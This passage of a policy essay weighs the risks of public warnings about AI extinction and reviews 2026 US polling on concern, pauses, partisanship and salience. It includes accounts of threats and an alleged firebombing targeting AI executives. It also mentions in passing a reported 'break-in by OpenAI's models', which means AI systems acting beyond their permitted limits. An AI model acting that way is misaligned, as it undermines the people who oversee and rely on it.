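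Publicity about superintelligence could, however, make governments more inclined to treat a dangerous technology as a prize. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. The commission was worried about competition, and there is no good reason to blame talk of extinction for its advice, but the recommendation shows how readily a government can see such a technology this way.

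### Whether extinction talk helps the companies

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made the best-known version of the hype objection in Undark after the extinction statement of 2023. "Doomsaying is great marketing", he wrote, because a product that could end the world must be extraordinary, and businesses will fear being left behind without it. He thought most signatories were sincere, but he also suspected market forces. He expected action on extinction to amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations, which would cost companies far less than repairing the damage their products already do. (His related claim, that such talk distracts people from present harms, is one that researchers have since tested.)

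The companies' conduct partly supports him. Altman signed the statement soon after warning that OpenAI might leave Europe if regulation became too burdensome. He withdrew the threat within days, but that June *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI law. Critics similarly accuse Anthropic of using its safety message as cover while it releases ever more powerful systems.

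Calo's prediction about policy has been less accurate. In 2024 California legislators passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut those models down. Its supporters openly cited catastrophic risk, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The governor vetoed the bill, as the companies wanted, but they had to fight a demand that went well beyond workshops. Leading the Future's spending against Bores is also hard to explain if warnings about AI reliably bring the industry easier rules.

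Fear also does not seem to make the public like AI companies. Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026), in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, report that executives are reconsidering how they talk about their products to an increasingly wary public. Investors and business customers may still find the same talk impressive.

One of Calo's readers replied that the signatories might be warning people because they believed the warning. This is at least the simplest explanation for Hinton's warnings, since he left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely. The hype objection is more of a problem for campaigners who rely on executives. ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public*, a guide from a group that campaigns against superintelligence, suggests answering sceptics by pointing out that the heads of the companies are worried too. It quotes an estimate by Dario Amodei,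 the head of Anthropic, of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe. A listener who already thinks that executives exaggerate to sell their products will take this as confirmation. The guide also quotes Hinton and Bengio, who are less open to this suspicion.

### Polarisation

Most people have no time to study AI, so they take cues from politicians they trust and react against those they dislike. If one party adopts the cause, the other party's voters may reject it without considering the argument. Officials may then risk losing support if they follow the evidence on a technical question, such as whether a safety test works, because voters see their answer as a sign of party loyalty.

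Climate change is the usual example of how a public warning can backfire. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found in *Party Cues in the News* (2021) that Republican voters grew more sceptical of climate change in response to Democratic politicians' messages in news coverage. The voters were reacting to who was speaking as well as to what was said.

Two vaccines offer a closer comparison, because the science behind them was similar. *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (2013), by the legal scholar Dan Kahan, compares the hepatitis B and HPV vaccines, which both protect against sexually transmitted viruses that can cause cancer. American states added the hepatitis B vaccine to school requirements with little controversy, mostly through public-health agencies, and many parents first heard of it from their child's doctor. The maker of the HPV vaccine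 campaigned for state legislatures to make it compulsory for girls, and parents heard of it through a partisan fight. Kahan attributed the difference in public reaction to how people had learned about each vaccine.

His comparison favours quiet work through agencies, but only where a suitable agency exists. States already had authority over school vaccinations, whereas most of the binding rules that safety campaigners want for AI would need new laws, which the parties would argue over. Data centres and jobs had also brought AI into the midterm campaigns, and safety researchers could not have kept it out by staying silent about extinction. The complaint that Bannon and Sanders shared had shown that the politics of AI were not simply those of climate change. Campaigners can protect this support across parties by recruiting speakers from both, but they cannot stop a president or a presidential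 candidate from making the cause look partisan.

### Hasty policy and despair

Frightened governments sometimes choose remedies that do more harm than the danger. After the nuclear accident at Fukushima in 2011, Japan shut down its reactors, and electricity prices rose. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that more people died because they could not afford enough heating than died from the accident.

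The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a halt to AI development could go wrong in a similar way. Alignment researchers learn by experimenting on new models, so they would learn less during a pause. Development might move to countries with fewer safeguards. Computer chips would keep improving, so companies could suddenly train much larger systems when the pause ended. A pause enforced by every major power would address the concern about development moving abroad, but not necessarily the other two.

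Japan's government was reacting to an accident, though, and people would have been very afraid whether or not anyone had campaigned beforehand. An AI accident could also lead to rushed policy. Legislators who had already debated what a pause should cover, and what would end it, would then have a better starting point than a proposal drafted that week. The danger of hasty policy is a reason for campaigners to explain a specific proposal and to start discussing it before a disaster.

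Fear can also make people give up. In a 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, Hickman and colleagues found that 56% agreed that humanity was doomed because of climate change, and 45% said their feelings about the climate affected their daily lives. A survey cannot separate the effect of campaigns from that of the climate itself. Experiments on frightening messages are more reassuring. Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples in *Appealing to Fear* (2015) and found that such messages generally changed attitudes and behaviour in the intended direction, especially when they told people what they could do. Most of the messages concerned matters such as smoking or cancer screening, where people can act to protect themselves. Nobody can protect themselves in this way against a superintelligence, and writing to a legislator is much less reassuring than quitting smoking.

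### Threats and violence

Someone who believes a company is about to kill everyone may come to see violence as self-defence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and committed critic of the AI risk movement, argues in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* that talk of imminent doom can radicalise vulnerable people even if nobody tells them to attack. Her example is Sam Kirchner, co-founder of Stop AI, a small group that has blockaded OpenAI's offices. In 2024 he said a criminal record didn't matter if everyone would soon be dead.

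According to Stop AI, Kirchner assaulted another member in November 2025 after being refused money, and made statements renouncing nonviolence. The group expelled him and warned the police and the AI companies. Callers told police that he had threatened to "murder people" at OpenAI's offices, which the company locked down on 21 November. He had disappeared and was still missing in April 2026, when *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) described the case. The evidence linking his beliefs to the alleged threat consists of his earlier statements and accounts from people who knew him.

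The most serious case began on 10 April 2026. Prosecutors allege in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026) that Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, travelled from Texas to kill the head of an AI company, whom news reports identified as Altman, and threw a Molotov cocktail at his home. He then allegedly went to the company's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair, and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Police say they found him with kerosene and a document calling for the killing of AI executives and investors.

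Thubron's *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity* reports that one part of the document was about "our impending extinction". The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) quotes an earlier blog post in which Moreno-Gama expressed the same fear. He has pleaded not guilty. His public defender said at a July hearing that he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Psychosis and fear of extinction are compatible explanations, since people who are ill often build their delusions from what they have read. It is impossible to know whether he would have attacked someone else if he had never read about AI.

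Other reported threats have no such connection on record. Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two people over a shot apparently fired from a car outside Altman's home and booked them for negligent discharge of a firearm. Ellis and colleagues describe a man who had applied to Anthropic under a false name and allegedly threatened employees' children as "punishment" for what he called a theft.

 

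In August a San Francisco man allegedly told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that he had Amodei "in his sights". Police had not arrested or charged him by early September, according to a San Francisco Standard report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Narc'd To The FBI After A Korean User Threatened To Bomb* (2026). In November a South Korean man typed a threat to blow up Anthropic's headquarters because he disliked the chatbot's answers. Police searched his flat, found no explosives, and accepted that he posed no danger. Counting every threat against an AI company as a result of extinction talk would therefore overstate the effect of that talk.

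Both activist groups had met Moreno-Gama online. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, said that he posted 34 messages on its public chat server over two years, and that a moderator warned him about one of them. Stop AI said that he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told yes. PauseAI argues that people with legitimate fears are more dangerous when they have no peaceful way to act on them. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, similarly told Goldman that ignoring such concerns can feed resentment and, at the margins, extreme behaviour. PauseAI has an obvious interest in this theory, and the cases don't show whether it is right. Stop AI did alert the police to Kirchner, but its ban on violent talk may have sent Moreno-Gama elsewhere.

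Most American voters in the 2023 YouGov poll agreed with the extinction statement, so one alleged firebomber is poor evidence that the belief usually makes people violent. Most who act on it choose nonviolent methods. The San Francisco Focal's *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026) reports that more than 100 people protested there on the day of the company's stock-market launch, and that police arrested four for blocking the entrance. But an attack needs only one person, and a larger audience will contain more people who are ill or desperate. Campaigners can at least explain why violence would not achieve their aims. Killing an executive would not stop his company, let alone its competitors, and it would discredit the people trying to negotiate a treaty.

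### Speaking to the public or working quietly

For years these worries helped keep many safety researchers away from public campaigns. Researchers could instead advise officials, work inside laboratories and publish technical papers without provoking a backlash or losing their access. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, challenged part of this thinking in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022). She thought people worried about AI had dismissed the idea of slowing it down too quickly, often because they assumed nobody could be persuaded.

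Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, argued in *The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public* (2023) that the field had neglected public pressure, which she called the "outside game", as opposed to the "inside game" of private influence. She wrote that the two could help each other, because a visible demand for a pause makes a moderate proposal easier for officials to accept.

In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Hubinger preferred a more technical route, responsible scaling policies (RSPs), in which a company commits to testing its models for dangerous abilities and stopping if its safeguards are inadequate. He argued that these policies, unlike a general call for a pause, specify what would trigger a pause and what would end it, and that governments could later make them compulsory. His approach depended on companies keeping their promises until a government acted, and he acknowledged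 that he worked for one of them, Anthropic.

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture attacked the quiet approach that same month in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They accused people in AI safety of privately wanting development to stop while publicly endorsing milder measures to appear reasonable. Officials who heard only the milder position would misjudge how worried their advisers were. The charge of concealment is serious, but someone can work quietly and still be frank. Akash Wasil did so in more than 50 meetings with congressional staff about AI risk in the spring of 2023, and he reported that many of the staff were willing to listen.

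Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent most of two decades on technical research. In 2024 it made policy and public communication its priorities and said it wanted governments to shut down frontier AI development. Its president, Nate Soares, argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that listeners take the danger more seriously when speakers don't seem embarrassed by it. He relied mostly on his own experience of such conversations, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

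There is still a strong case for quiet work if politics fails. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, imagined a reckless company where only about ten employees cared about catastrophic risk. Those employees could still adopt precautions that demanded little of the company, if researchers had prepared the precautions and colleagues would tolerate them. Public campaigners cannot replace such people, and could make their position harder if managers began to see safety staff as allies of the protesters outside.

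Since laboratory leaders signed the extinction statement, researchers have had much less reason to fear that mentioning extinction would make them look like cranks. By September 2026, with leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI calling for a slowdown, Hubinger was giving his own estimate of the danger in public. Silence also does less to prevent hype or a race now that the people with the most money and the largest audiences are already talking. But executives can now present the danger together with the remedy they prefer. If independent researchers leave the subject to them, the public will hear about it mainly from people with a financial stake in it.

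### Harms that careful campaigners can avoid

Campaigners' own guides address several of these objections. The Center for AI Safety advises people to avoid hyperbole and offer some source of hope, and ControlAI recommends staying calm, admitting uncertainty and ending with concrete steps. This advice should reduce despair, and also hasty policy if the concrete step is a well-designed proposal. The hype objection applies to publicity that relies on executives' authority or dwells on how astonishing their products are, but it applies little to an independent scientist who asks for rules that the companies oppose.

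Careful wording cannot remove the other risks. A government may take any warning about superintelligence as a reason to build it first, and a political party may reject any cause that its opponents adopt. Even a calm and accurate talk can reach someone who is losing touch with reality. Nobody has measured how large these risks are. They were probably a better reason for silence in 2010 than they are now, because a few researchers could still decide then whether most people heard about the danger.

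## What surveys show about awareness and concern

How much a public campaign can change depends on what people already think. American pollsters have asked about AI every year since 2021, but they rarely asked about human extinction for most of that time, so the longest-running series of polls uses a milder question.

### Concern about AI in daily life

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the results up to June 2026, when 3,488 adults took part.

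| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned | More concerned, aged 18–29 | More concerned, aged 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

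Almost all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, in the months after ChatGPT's release. The total has changed little since then, because shifts among age groups have largely cancelled each other out. In 2023, people aged 50 to 64 were 17 points more likely than people under 30 to be mainly concerned, but by 2026 they were 8 points less likely. The share of young adults who are mainly excited has also fallen, from a quarter in 2021 to 11% now.

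The question is about daily life, not extinction. A teacher who is tired of essays written by chatbots and a programmer who expects AI to kill everyone will both choose "more concerned". Someone who fears the distant future but likes the chatbot on her phone may choose "equally". The question also measures only which feeling is stronger, so a person who was slightly uneasy in 2023 and terrified in 2026 gives the same answer both times. The flat total since 2023 therefore can't show whether fear of a catastrophe has grown.

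Concern about jobs is a more likely reason than concern about extinction for the change among the young. In 2024, 61% of adults under 30 told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, and 73% said so in 2026. Among all adults, the figure rose from 64% to 71%. Young people's views on jobs and on AI changed over the same two years, but this doesn't prove that fear for their jobs turned them against AI.

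The pollster Gallup and Bentley University ask a different question, whether AI does more harm than good. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 40% of Americans thought so in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Pew found no such dip. The two pollsters do agree about young people. In Gallup's polls, the share of under-30s who see more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. But about half of all Gallup's respondents still say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good.

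### How many people have heard the warning

Nearly everyone in the United States has heard of AI. In 2022, 26% of Americans told Pew that they had heard or read a lot about it. By 2025, 47% had, and almost everyone else had heard a little. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania polled 1,330 adult citizens, and 78% said they had heard at least a moderate amount, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. Seven in ten of Gallup's respondents call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024.

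These figures are weak evidence of awareness of existential risk, because a person can know a lot about chatbots without having heard the idea that people might lose control of AI. The closest measure comes from a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, in which 69% of those polled said they had kept up with reports that the big AI companies wanted development to slow (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

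That is a very large audience for what used to be a niche subject, though it is probably a little smaller than it looks. People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, and some may remember that the companies wanted to slow down without knowing why. A pollster could check by asking what the companies were afraid of. Detailed knowledge must be much rarer, since even most of the machine-learning specialists Field surveyed were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence.

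### The polls of September 2026

In September 2026, after the break-in by OpenAI's models and a series of warnings from inside the AI companies, several national polls asked Americans directly about the danger. The Quinnipiac University Poll in Connecticut reported the highest figure, in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports the results of a poll that the news site Politico commissioned from the London firm Public First. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a survey by CBS and the polling company YouGov. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a poll about the pace of development by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation. The questions are paraphrased below.

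| Poll | Dates in September | Adults | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 | 2,064 | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate (17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate) |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 | 2,051 | Whether they worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most do |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 | 1,277 | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
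| Quinnipiac | 24–27 | 1,202 | How concerned they are that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% concerned (38% very, 35% somewhat) |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 | 2,140 | Whether AI in the United States is developing too fast | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |

Quinnipiac and Politico both asked about the end of humanity, and their headline figures are ten points apart. An October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos seemed to give a completely different answer. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% of Americans in that poll saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. Depending on the poll, a headline could say that three-quarters of Americans fear extinction or that only a third do.

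Most of the difference comes from which answers are added together. Quinnipiac's 73% includes everyone who was "somewhat" concerned, and Politico's 63% includes everyone who called the risk "moderate". If we count only the strongest answers, 38% were very concerned in the Quinnipiac poll and 37% called the risk significant or almost certain in the Politico poll, which is close to ABC's 33%. Being very concerned is not the same as believing that the risk is high, so the agreement may be partly luck. Still, it's reasonable to conclude that between a third and two-fifths of Americans took the danger very seriously in the autumn of 2026, and that another quarter to a third were somewhat worried.

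Quinnipiac's wording also made it easy to express concern, because it asked about the prospect that future systems "could potentially" threaten human survival. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sensibly answer "somewhat concerned" because the loss would be so large, without expecting a catastrophe. In April 2023, YouGov asked more bluntly whether people were concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race on Earth, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Concern has probably risen since then, but we can't tell by how much from YouGov's 46% and Quinnipiac's 73%, because the pollsters used different wording and samples.

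In Politico's poll, 17% said that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. Some of these people surely believe it, but others may have picked the top of the scale to express anger or fear, and some probably didn't read the question. Pew once tested people who volunteer for online surveys by asking whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of those under 30 said yes. Public First conducted Politico's poll online. If it recruited volunteers, as many fast online polls do, careless answers will have inflated the rarer and more extreme responses. Pew, AP-NORC and the ABC poll use randomly selected panels, which reduces this problem.

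People who worry about AI may have dangers other than autonomous machines in mind. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents. In the ABC poll, extinction ranked below all the other risks that The Pulse of NH reports. Of those polled, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of many jobs disappearing, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 54% of growing inequality. People can hold several of these concerns at once, but campaigners should not assume that the 73% of Americans who worry about human survival all worry about loss of control.

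### Questions about slowing down

Wording matters at least as much when pollsters ask what should be done. Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do, and 77% chose some form of restraint: 30% wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing down would be good. When Politico asked about a pause, 48% were in favour and 31% wanted development to continue.

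The polls gave different results within a fortnight because their questions differed, not because Americans changed their minds. Nearly a third of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or gave no answer, and only 13% thought that slowing down would be bad, so among people who took a side, the majority in favor of slowing down was about four to one. Politico reported no option between pausing and carrying on. Someone who wants companies to take more care, but not to stop, fits Quinnipiac's second option but neither of Politico's. CBS also concluded from its own survey that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

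The highest support was for a rule with an appealing purpose. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The question was vague about what slower development would mean, and fewer people would probably have agreed if it had mentioned a delayed cancer drug or a Chinese company taking the lead. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which came closer to a real choice, 73% said that safe and responsible development mattered more for the United States, and 23% preferred staying ahead of other countries. So a majority favored safety in at least one poll that mentioned international competition, although respondents didn't have to give anything up by choosing it.

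Most Americans seem to have thought that AI was advancing too quickly even before AI executives said so. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February, 63% said this. In AP-NORC's poll seven months later, after the summer's incidents and the September warnings, 64% did. Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose, and AP-NORC asked specifically about the United States. These differences could hide a small rise, but probably not a large one.

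Two 2026 polls about jobs show why survey figures need to be compared carefully. In Gallup's, 79% of respondents said that AI would reduce the number of American jobs within ten years, while in Pew's, 71% said that it would lead to fewer jobs over 20 years. The longer period should have produced the higher figure, unless many people expect lost jobs to return. Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 14% chose, and this could account for the whole gap.

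### When a change may be chance

The Straits Times reported that 39% of Americans in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since pollsters first asked the question in March. The rise from August may not reflect a change in opinion, because two polls of different people would rarely give exactly the same result even if opinion had stayed the same.

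To see how much difference luck can make, let *p* be the share of people who give an answer and *n* the number of people polled. In a simple random sample, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the poll's result and the true figure, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For September this is √(0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277), or about 1.36 percentage points. If the August poll was about the same size, its standard error was 1.34 points. Both polls can miss, so the standard error of the *difference* between them is larger than either one:

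√(1.36² + 1.34²) ≈ 1.9 points.

Statisticians usually treat a difference as more than chance when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which luck would produce only one time in 20. The reported rise of 3 points is below that threshold, which is about 3.7 points here. If opinion had not changed, two such polls would differ by 3 points or more about 12% of the time.

The true uncertainty is somewhat greater. Pollsters give extra weight to groups they have too few of, such as young men, which makes the results less stable. A simple random sample of 2,140 people would have a margin of error of 2.1 points, but AP-NORC gives 2.9 for its September poll of that size. The published figures are also rounded, so 36% and 39% could be 36.4% and 38.6%. In any series of monthly polls, one month has to be the highest, even if opinion isn't changing.

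The true figure may well have risen in September, by 3 points or by 5, but Reuters and Ipsos would need about 2,000 people in each poll for a 3-point rise just to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Chance can't plausibly explain the 14-point rise in Pew's series, from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, in national samples of this kind.

Results for smaller groups have larger margins of error. The topline document for the same September poll, from AP-NORC (2026), gives margins of 4.3 points for Democrats, 4.7 for Republicans and 6.6 for independents, so a 5-point shift among independents would be almost meaningless. The margin of error covers only chance differences in who was sampled, not the effects of a badly worded question. The gap between the share who are "very concerned" and the share who are "at least somewhat concerned" is ten times as large as the sampling error in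 most of these polls.

### High concern, low priority

A survey respondent can say they are very concerned about AI, inflation and the state of the roads without saying which matters most. Politicians care more about salience, the importance people give an issue relative to others, which pollsters measure by asking respondents to choose between issues or rank them.

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of AI risk, surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. AI ranked low among their worries, but for many of the higher-ranked problems, more people expected AI to make them worse than better. The foundation saw this as an opportunity for campaigners to connect AI to what people already cared about.

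The survey came before the incidents of 2026, so the American midterm elections were a chance to see whether AI had risen among voters' concerns. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues they expected to matter most to voters. Inflation and the cost of living were on 93% of their lists, and AI or data centres were on 6%.

Voters gave AI more weight than that in an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults conducted between 8 and 12 October. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 35% included AI among the issues most important to their vote. Respondents could name several issues, however, and 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care and 64% the war with Iran, so those who named AI won't necessarily base their vote on it.

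In October, Gallup asked 1,057 registered voters to rate each issue separately. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the war ranked highest. Half of voters called the economy extremely important to their vote, and half said the same of health care, while climate change came last of 11 topics at 29%, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*. EconoTimes puts the construction of data centres one point higher, at 30%. That is a respectable share for a subject few voters had thought about two years earlier, but it gives little support to hopes that AI would decide the election.

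AI ranked highest in a September poll by Emerson College, where the regulation of AI came immediately after immigration and petrol prices. By contrast, UA.News' *Emerson ranked war with Iran first among voting factors* also reports a Pew poll that let voters name their most important issue in their own words. Government ethics came second to the economy with just 9%, so AI can't have received more than that. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that on election day, about 4 in 10 voters told the Associated Press that the economy was the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 said the state of democracy. That leaves about 3 in 10 voters for all other issues combined.

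The Seismic result still held in the United States in November 2026, with a qualification. Many voters now said AI was one of the issues they cared about, but it was the main issue for only a few. The share choosing AI fell as the choice narrowed, from 35% when people could pick several issues to the 1% whom Buchanan found voting mainly because of it. One reason may be that people expect AI to hurt others more than themselves. In Pew's February survey, 40% thought AI would be bad for society over the next 20 years and 31% thought it would be bad for them personally. In the ABC poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but respondents split evenly on whether it was good or bad for them.

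The 35% figure combines several concerns, because AP-NORC's respondents chose "artificial intelligence", which covers electricity bills and jobs as well as loss of control. Existential risk by itself must be less salient than AI as a whole, but we can't tell from these polls how much less. People can still be sincerely concerned about a risk they rank low. Few people would name nuclear war as their main reason for choosing a congressman, for example, but nearly all of them want to avoid it.

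### Young and old

Young Americans use AI more than older Americans, and in several polls they dislike it more. Pew found in February that 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. Yet 48% of those under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 or more. In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 and 53% of those over 40 thought AI was bad for society. AP-NORC's respondents under 30 were also more worried than those over 60, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

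This is some evidence against the view that fear of AI comes from ignorance and will fade as people get used to it. Experience may even be part of the cause, since young people are entering the jobs that chatbots can already do. But on Pew's question about concern and excitement, people over 65 were still the most worried group in June 2026, at 59%, four points above the under-30s. These questions are also about AI in general, so they don't show that the young worry more about extinction.

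### Democrats and Republicans

Democrats are more alarmed than Republicans on every measure below, which is relevant to the earlier worry that AI could become a party cause, as climate change did. The last two rows, from Politico's poll, divide people by their 2024 presidential vote instead of by party.

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg, February–March) | 77% | 53% | 24 |
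| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov, September) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| There is a high risk of human extinction (ABC, October) | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| AI development should pause (Politico, September) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity (Politico, September) | 72% | 61% | 11 |

The second row comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). These gaps are too large to be due to chance, at least where the samples are as big as AP-NORC's, but the parties are not on opposite sides. Majorities of Republicans think that AI is moving too fast and that the government has done too little. In Politico's poll, 17% of each camp thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. About 8 in 10 Americans told AP-NORC that keeping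 AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, with little difference between the parties.

The gap is also smaller on the two questions about the end of humanity than on those about regulation and pace. People who already disagree about how much government should do will disagree about regulating AI too, whatever they think of the danger. Extinction was less closely tied to an existing political dispute, at least until President Trump called the warnings a "hoax", as The Pulse of NH notes. Many Republican voters take cues from him.

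Pew's figures on trust suggest that opinion about AI can divide along party lines quickly. In 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Trump, the figures were 61% and 74%. Voters were judging the people in office more than the regulation of AI. Distrust of AI companies was nearly equal in 2024, at 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats, but two years later it was 53% and 65%. Pew had all these results months before the September warnings, so the warnings did not cause the split.

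AI was still less partisan than other subjects in early 2026. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump had. Democrats and Republicans differed by 65 points on AI regulation, and by 75 or 76 on immigration, inflation and the economy. Annenberg's Matt Levendusky thought either party could win voters by persuading them that it had the right approach.

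So far, neither party has won most Americans' trust on AI. Labow reports that 23% trusted the Democrats to handle AI better, 21% trusted the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither. In a July Pew survey, 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy (Pew Research Center 2026). In a May CBS poll, two-thirds doubted that government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI (CBS News 2026). Trust in AI companies' leaders was also low, with 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents having little or no trust in them, including 45% who had none. The public is sympathetic to action on AI risk but doesn't much trust anyone who could take it, which is a problem for any proposal that relies on a regulator or on companies' promises.

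### Other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries how concerned or excited they were about AI. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited. The share was highest in the United States and Italy, at about 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. Some of these answers reflect large differences in awareness. About half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot about AI, compared with only around one in seven in India and one in eight in Kenya.

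The ranking doesn't follow wealth or technical skill. South Korea is rich, makes advanced chips and uses AI widely, and its people are among the least concerned. Trust in government, memories of earlier technologies and hopes for economic growth may all contribute, but a survey taken once can't separate their effects. A campaign message that works in Ohio may fail in Seoul. These differences also affect the argument about consent, because people in different countries would probably give different answers if asked whether to build a superintelligence.

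There is much less evidence from outside the United States on extinction itself. In January 2025 YouGov polled about 2,300 British adults for ControlAI, and 60% supported outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. ControlAI campaigns for such a ban and chose the questions, so the figure warrants caution. The Future of Life Institute's American poll that year has the same weakness and found a similar result, with 64% opposed to superintelligence until it is proven safe. European opinion on AI risk may be close to American opinion, but two campaigners' polls are weak evidence of this, and polls from India, Nigeria or Brazil would be more valuable than another one from Britain.

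### Experts and the public

In 2024 Pew also surveyed 1,013 people in the United States who had written papers for or spoken at AI conferences, along with 5,410 ordinary adults. Of the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public, and 15% were more concerned than excited, compared with 51%. While 56% of the experts expected AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years, 17% of the public did. The public was also more likely to expect fewer jobs, by 64% to 39%.

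The experts' optimism may come from selection and financial interest as well as their understanding of AI, since people who think a technology is promising are more likely to make a career of it, and a career in AI pays well. Experts also know more about what AI can do for medicine or science, where the public is hopeful too. In Annenberg's poll, medical research was the only area where a majority, 57%, expected AI to do good.

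The gap is smaller or absent on other questions. In Pew's survey, 56% of the experts and 58% of the public worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Both groups also ranked extinction below some other risks. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed were more worried about false information than about a powerful AI with badly set goals, and the ABC poll's respondents put hacking and lost jobs well above extinction.

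These surveys cannot show whether the public thinks extinction is more likely than experts do. AI Impacts asked researchers for a probability, and their median answer in the latest round was 10%. Politico had respondents choose a phrase, and the typical respondent chose "moderate risk". A person who thinks there is a 10% chance that everyone will die could reasonably call that risk moderate, significant or enormous. To compare the two groups, someone would have to ask both the same question with the same answer options. Pollsters have mostly avoided asking the public for probabilities because many people find them difficult and answer "50%" when they mean they have no idea.

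## What experiments show when people hear the argument

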